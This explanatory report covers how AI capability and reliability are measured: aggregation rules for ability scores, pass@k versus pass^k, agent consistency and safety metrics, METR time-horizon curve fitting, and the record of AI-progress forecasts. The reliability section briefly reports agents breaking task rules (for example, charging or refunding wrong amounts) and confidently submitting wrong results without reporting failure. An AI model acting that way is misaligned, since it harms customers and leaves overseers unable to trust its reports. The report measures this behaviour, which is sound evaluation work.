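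Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose supports stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so they experience an average gap of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who considers gaps over 6 metres unsafe should refuse to cross, even though the published average is below that limit. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

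Doubling the number of supports shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Even the original bridge is useful if the walker can see the supports, because they can keep to the short spans. Likewise, a model that signals when it is unsure can be worth using even if it would not be without the signal.

Weaknesses hold a system back for a different reason in Gans's model than in Kremer's, where a weak step spoils good work elsewhere. In Gans's model, the system's strengths are intact, but users cannot safely rely on them because they can't tell them apart from its weaknesses. A lower exponent would not fix the misleading average. The 6.8 metres is an ordinary average, weighted by how much time the walker spends on each span. Gans's argument therefore supports weighting test results by how often users meet each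 kind of task, and publishing how well a model recognises its own errors. How much the weights would matter in practice depends on how often real users encounter the gaps, which Gans assumes rather than measures.

### What correlated benchmark scores show

Fourati cites a correlation between abilities in people, and researchers have looked for the same correlation in AI. They use factor analysis, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on that factor, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.58 or more between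 any two of them.

The paper takes this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues for a simpler explanation, that the common factor is often a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better on everything, and nothing comparable happens in human populations. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) likewise calls the analogy with human testing mathematical, not cognitive.

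These studies don't strongly support either side. The correlations show that models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at reading, but not that poor reading would limit what a given model can do with its mathematics. Training a larger model on more data could improve both abilities even if neither affects the other. Such data also can't show which exponent is better, because the average and the strict scores nearly agree when abilities rise and fall together.

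Factor analysis also cannot detect the weakness that matters most in the dispute over GPT-5. If every model in a sample scores zero for storing memories, that score does not vary, so it cannot correlate with anything.

### How to measure the elasticity

To estimate the elasticity, evaluators would need to change one ability at a time within the same system and measure how much work it finishes. They could shorten the context window, erase the model's notes between sessions, block its searches, or replace images with descriptions. The comparison on Raven's matrices is half of such an experiment, because it changed what the models could perceive but not how well they could reason.

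A full version of the test needs at least two abilities, each set low and high, in every combination. Suppose there are two abilities, each scored 10 when low and 90 when high, and the system completes 10% of jobs when both are low and 90% when both are high. The completion rates when one is low and the other is high then show which aggregation rule is right.

| Rule | Jobs completed with one ability low and one high | Gain from raising the second ability when the first is low | Gain when the first is high |
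|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 50% | 40 points | 40 points |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 30% | 20 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean (p = -1) | 18% | 8 | 72 |
| Minimum | 10% | 0 | 80 |

With 100 jobs in each combination, the standard error would be 5 points at most, small enough to separate the average from the stricter rules if the ability settings are far apart. With abilities at 60 and 80, the arithmetic and harmonic means differ by only 1.4 points, and telling them apart would take about 4,000 jobs. Jagged systems are therefore much more useful for this purpose than balanced ones.

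There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for the abilities in the AGI Score. Any estimate would depend on how evaluators scale each ability, since rescaling a test so that guessing earns zero changes the exponent that best fits the same results. The elasticity probably also differs between pairs of abilities. Search can often replace recall, but good reasoning helps little with a diagram that the model cannot read. A power mean applies one elasticity to every pair, so if experiments confirmed these differences, evaluators would have to group the abilities that can replace one another before applying a stricter rule across the groups.

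## How dependable must success be before it counts?

An AI agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next. Its score therefore depends on how many attempts it gets and how many of them must succeed. If r is the probability of success on one try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 - (1 - r)^k

and the probability of success on every try is

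r^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each try is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times. Researchers call these two measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of tries.

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with good tests can run an agent eight times and keep any version that passes. An airline that lets an agent handle refunds needs every customer to get the right answer. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack can discard the failures, so even a 5% success rate gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. For dangerous abilities, success on at least one try is usually the most relevant measure.

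### Why an average success rate is not enough

Both formulas need r, the success rate on a single task. Evaluators often have only an average over many tasks, and using that average for r can give badly wrong answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares this pattern with an agent that has an even chance of success on every task, assuming that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third.

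| | Even chance on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in eight tries | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Eight successes in eight tries | 0.4% | 33.5% |

For a given average success rate, differences between tasks can only raise the chance of succeeding every time and lower the chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that the effect is large in METR's data, which cover 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. If repeated runs were independent and success depended only on the system and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

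Repeated attempts help less than the simple formula predicts, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. But failures that always occur on the same tasks are easier to manage than random ones, because a company can learn which tasks not to give the agent.

### Reliability across fifteen models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of dependability separately from accuracy. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

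Each model attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each model to rate its confidence after it finished. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, which covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same;
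- robustness to reworded instructions, tool failures and changes of format;
- predictability, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, which covers how often a model breaks the rules of the task and how much harm that could do.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and were much better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. Their outcomes were still inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, which makes their behaviour vary more from run to run.

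Calibration improved, but on GAIA, models got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest got worse. A model that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several still had trouble when the user rephrased a request.

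Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task by taking the share p of runs that succeeded and calculating (2p - 1)². The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five give 0.36. The metric is meant to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that never completes anything gets a perfect consistency score.

An agent can become more useful and less consistent at the same time. Suppose its true success rate on every task rises from 5% to 50% and then to 95%. Its consistency score falls from 0.81 to 0 and then returns to 0.81, while its chance of five successes in a row rises from almost nothing to 3% and then to 77%. Because an agent can improve for someone who needs repeated success while its consistency score stays flat, evaluators should publish the rate of repeated success beside that score.

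The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, so high scores can offset low ones. Consistency of outcome, which matters most to many users, makes up only a ninth of the total. Robustness to tool failures and robustness to format changes together make up two ninths, and most models were already close to the maximum on both. The total rose so little partly because these two scores had almost no room to improve.

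Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still look good in it. They treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. Their safety score is

1 - (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This formula still averages over the rare disasters. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks. Keeping the score separate helps, but a buyer also needs to see the number of severe violations. In these tests severe violations were rare, and the most common problem on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

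The evidence has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and a different one might have changed the results. GPT-4o, an AI model, judged the safety violations. Where possible, the researchers set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. Agents in real use often run at higher temperatures and may be less consistent. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover the leading systems of late 2026.

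One objection to scoring consistency separately is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Under the scoring formula, the consistency score can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1 at an average accuracy of 90%, but cannot be below 0.96 at 99%. Separate consistency scores are therefore most informative on tasks that models still often fail, though an agent with 99% accuracy can do serious harm in the remaining 1% of cases.

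### What success rate is enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A user can catch an assistant's mistakes before they do damage, while an autonomous system's mistakes take effect immediately.

The success rate a task requires depends on how much harm a failure does relative to the benefit of a success. Let r be the success rate and L the harm from a failure divided by the benefit from a success. Delegating the task is worthwhile if r is greater than L × (1 - r), or equivalently if L is less than r / (1 - r). At a success rate of 50%, the harm from a failure must be less than the benefit from a success. At 80% it must be less than four times the benefit, and at 90% less than nine times.

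In a January 2026 note on misreadings of its work, METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are damaging and the results are hard to check. By the same formula, 98% is the break-even rate when a failure loses 49 times as much as a success gains. When results are easy to check, L falls and a much lower success rate is enough. This is one reason programmers adopted AI coding assistants long before the assistants were dependable.

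### Time horizons at different success rates

Each of METR's time horizons is defined for a specific success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours. The four hours measure how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

To measure it, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. Where nobody has produced a reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates their success rate to the length of the task. A March 2026 analysis by METR gives the formula as

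r = 1 / (1 + e^(-β × ln(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate r:

horizon at rate r = h × (1/r - 1)^(1/β)

The table applies this to a system with h = 4 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6, and adds the break-even cost of failure from the previous calculation.

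| Required success rate | Highest cost of a failure, relative to the gain from a success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 6 minutes |
| 98% | 49 | 22 seconds |
| 99% | 99 | 7 seconds |

All five horizons describe the same system, so the headline figure can fall from hours to seconds without any change in the system's abilities. The size of the drop depends heavily on the slope. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the forum user tdko gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.8. That slope would give the four-hour system a 99% horizon of about 45 seconds.

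### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

A company that needs 99% reliability would prefer a 99% horizon, but METR argues that nobody can measure one with current benchmarks. Measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and the whole set that METR used until mid-2026 had about 230. Even a perfect result on 300 tasks would only just show that an agent's success rate is above 99%, by the same arithmetic as for GPT-5's zero on memory storage.

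Faulty tasks cause even more trouble. If mistakes in the instructions or marking make 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent can score above 98%, so every agent's estimated 99% horizon is zero, while its 50% horizon hardly changes. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require very short tasks, as the seven seconds in the table suggests, and METR expects such tasks to be difficult to design and time reliably.

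The result would also depend on how the curve treats very easy tasks. In one of its alternative fits, METR capped the success rate at 99.5% even on trivial tasks, because some research suggests that people fail about one in every 100 to 200 of them. That cap would cut the 99% horizon in the table from seven seconds to two. A cap of 99% would cut it to zero.

METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve. METR warned in its January note that the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% figure. In METR's tests, the curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit had the same slope for every model, and Nguyen and Fithian also found that sharing the slope improved predictions. With a shared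 slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two trends must match. Only a large number of very reliable results could show whether real performance at 99% follows the curve.

The shared curve can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model then gets better at long tasks and no worse at anything else. The new fit might have a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, which would lower the 80% horizon to 12 minutes.

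METR found a real example of the opposite. It took the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon.

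Replacing METR's standard curve with the other reasonable curves it tried lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. An 80% horizon quoted as the cautious figure may therefore be low partly because of METR's choice of curve. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

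Equal proportional increases in the horizon do not always mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with the time it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of several models from 2025 fall in or near this flat region, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

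### How precise the measurements are

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, none of which took people more than 30 hours, so a handful of tasks could change its result considerably. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks where it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. In May 2026,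 when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The long-run trend is more dependable than any single reading because it covers a wide range of task lengths. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the task lengths. A systematic error in those lengths could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's stronger testers tended to attempt the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

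On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest measurements, which use longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the 80% horizon would be much shorter. For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours using GPT-5's ratio between the two, and under four hours using the slope of 0.6 from the table.

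The same update has much weaker results for work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks that a program can mark therefore does not guarantee dependable work elsewhere. METR had already found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models misread what was on the screen.

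Results from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those for real work at two developers. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR-style horizons. But the choice of curve could not plausibly explain a gap this large, since METR's alternative curves changed the 80% horizon by a factor of two at most, and usually upwards.

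### Measuring AI against human reliability

Another criticism of fixed success rates is that people fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the same kind of curve to the human attempts in METR's data. The people METR tested had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. This is possible because METR bases a task's length on successful attempts alone, so a task can count as 98 minutes long even if half the people who tried it failed. The human curve also predicts a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks, so requiring an AI system to succeed on half of them would set a standard far above the predicted human rate.

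The analysis therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. It is the point where the two curves cross:

ln t = (β_A × ln h_A - β_H × ln h_H) / (β_A - β_H)

For the AI system (subscript A), GPT-5, β_A is about 0.82 and h_A is 137 minutes. For the human group (subscript H), β_H is about 0.55 and h_H is 98 minutes. The curves cross at around four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the human group on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones, because human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

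Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. On this view, a fixed success rate makes AI progress towards human level look much slower than it has been.

The formula becomes unstable as the two slopes approach each other, because their difference is in the denominator. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards, had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. The analysis warns against taking that figure seriously. In the analysis's units, the rounded slopes were 0.40 for Claude and 0.38 for people. If Claude's slope were 0.41, its horizon would be nearly a thousand times shorter.

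Claude's horizon depends just as heavily on the human group, whose fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was only about 22%. METR considers this a weak baseline because participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks and often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If better-motivated people would have succeeded on 50% of those tasks, Claude's horizon drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gets 39.4 minutes on the same assumption, which moves it ahead of Claude.

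The 1.9-month doubling time is therefore poor evidence about how fast AI is improving. A steady rise in an AI system's slope makes the crossing point increase rapidly towards infinity even if its success rates change only modestly. But the criticism of fixed rates is sound for one purpose, which is choosing between an agent and a contractor. An employer should compare the two on the same tasks, since an agent that succeeds 60% of the time may be the better choice if the contractor would succeed only 40% of the time. METR could make that comparison much more useful by paying people enough to persist with the long tasks.

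Even a fair comparison of success rates would leave out how each worker fails. A contractor who cannot finish a job often knows it and can say so, whereas an agent may confidently submit a wrong result. Suppose both succeed 80% of the time, and each success gains 1 unit, each reported failure loses 2, and each unreported failure loses 20. If the contractor reports every failure and the agent reports none, the contractor gains an average of 0.4 units per job and the agent loses an average of 3.2. The agent would need to succeed more than 95% of the time to break even.

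## Which way have forecasts of AI progress been wrong?

The choice of composite score can move a simple forecast of human-level AI by more than seven years. Between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025), the average score rose from 27% to 58%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% around the end of 2028. The coherence score rose from 7% to 24% over the same period, and the same method puts it at 100% around mid-2036.

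These two lines contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. A system can only average 100% if it gets full marks on all ten abilities, which also makes its coherence score 100%. But on the second line, the predicted coherence score at the end of 2028 is about 47%.

Two data points are too few to establish that progress is linear. If each score instead kept growing at the same percentage rate as between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average would reach 100% in spring 2027 and the coherence score in spring 2028.

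A straight-line forecast suits the coherence score especially badly, because the score can jump when a very weak ability improves. Raising GPT-5's memory storage to 30% would bring its score to 55%, a level the straight line doesn't reach until early 2030.

Adam Khoja made a forecast by going through the abilities one at a time. Khoja and Hiscott sorted the remaining gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the move to today's model architecture. They judged that ordinary work would be enough for everything except memory storage, which needed a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a later repost of his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that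 newer models had increased his confidence in these dates.

A system that scores 95% must earn at least half marks for memory storage, so Khoja's forecast is largely about when a developer will solve that problem. The strict rule would hardly change the forecast, because any system that averages 95% has a coherence score of at least 93%. The two scores differ more for GPT-5 than they do at that level.

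### Benchmark scores have mostly risen faster than predicted

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022 from 169 people, including experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

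| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all of these scores, so the four surprises are not independent. The surprises are still large, and they don't reflect general pessimism about technology. The same participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, even the participants' median forecasts did no better than a formula that extended existing trends.

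The institute has since set up a standing panel, which included 339 experts when its first results came out in late 2025. That winter, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment below the article points out that this was five of 15 problems, so the score is imprecise. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

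In another round, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was already more than four-fifths of what the experts had expected by the end of the year.

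People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity | At time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
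|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
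| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, clearly too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The 2026 edition closed in January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and its year-end questions cannot be fully scored until the year is over. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published separate predictions for 2026 in mid-January. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast for METR's 50% time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March.

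### FrontierMath Tier 4

The largest surprise on a single benchmark came from FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch AI added to its mathematics benchmark in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, though *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports 6.3%. Epoch AI suggested on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

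Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the benchmark in autumn 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in early 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the benchmark saturated, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a revision in June corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 were impossible to get right as originally marked, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the old version, and the starting score of 5% would correspond to about 8% on the 31 sound problems. The revision therefore explains very little of the rise, though it means the earlier scores understated what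 models could do.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those, compared with 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The difference was not statistically significant, but the opposite would be expected if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers.

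Researchers were even further off about open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate their own development and become superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Even this unusually aggressive scenario was therefore closer to the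 truth than the panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro.

### Practical effects: errors in both directions

Forecasts of AI revenue were far too low. If benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, forecasts of its practical effects should have been too high. The median revenue forecast in the 2025 survey was about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that respondents who expected revenue to triple from the correct figure would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

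Revenue measures what customers pay, not how much time they save. METR measured time directly in a randomised trial (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

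| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | -39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | -38% |
| Developers' prediction beforehand | -24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | -20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The economists expected a job that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it, but it took 119. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had saved them time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the code. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers, and they knew their own code unusually well. The trial also used models from early 2025, which are now far behind current ones.

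METR's second study, which began in August 2025, suggested that AI was now speeding developers up. Developers who had taken part in the first study needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these results as speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.04 times and adds that METR thought they were too low. Developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part, since they would have had to do some tasks without it. The experts were wrong about the tools of early 2025, but a substantial speed-up may have come only a year or so later.

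Surveys give much larger numbers. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about four times in April 2026, according to the same update. In METR's first trial, developers thought a job that took 119 minutes had taken 80, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.5 would still leave a speed-up of 2.7 times, but nobody knows whether its staff make the same error.

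Forecasts of how much work AI can do unaided have also been too high in at least one comparison. Naam estimates that the time horizons in *AI 2027*, at an 80% success rate, are more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on real internal work. The comparison covers two companies and depends on how each defines a task, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

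Prominent public predictions have done badly too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and four had failed, all by predicting faster progress than occurred. Three of the failures were about work, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was about the mathematics olympiad. The site deliberately picks the most prominent claims, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

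An older set of forecasts shows a similar split. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of forecasts on a public prediction site, found that participants underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

### Caution in climate science

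Climate scientists have a longer record of cautious forecasts. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists had tended to underestimate important effects of climate change. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one.

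Sea level is one of their main examples. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the panel did not think it understood the process well enough to estimate it. The panel said so in its report, but leaving out the acceleration amounted to counting it as zero, so anyone who took 59 centimetres as the worst case was misled.

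Forecasts of warming itself do not show the same bias. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They found that 10 were consistent with later observations, or 14 after correcting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The projections did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming. Brysse and colleagues' argument therefore applies much better to expert assessments that leave out poorly understood processes than to models that simulate the main process directly.

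### Would a cautious index have improved the forecasts?

Nobody can test the coherence score's record as a forecasting tool, because it exists for only two models on the ten abilities. But the 2025 survey allows a rough test of caution in general. If the respondents had reduced every predicted rise by a quarter, five of the seven median forecasts would have been less accurate, and only those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern would have improved. The FrontierMath forecast would have dropped from 40% to 30.5%, further from the actual result of 40.7%. The revenue forecast would have dropped from $16 billion to about $13 billion.

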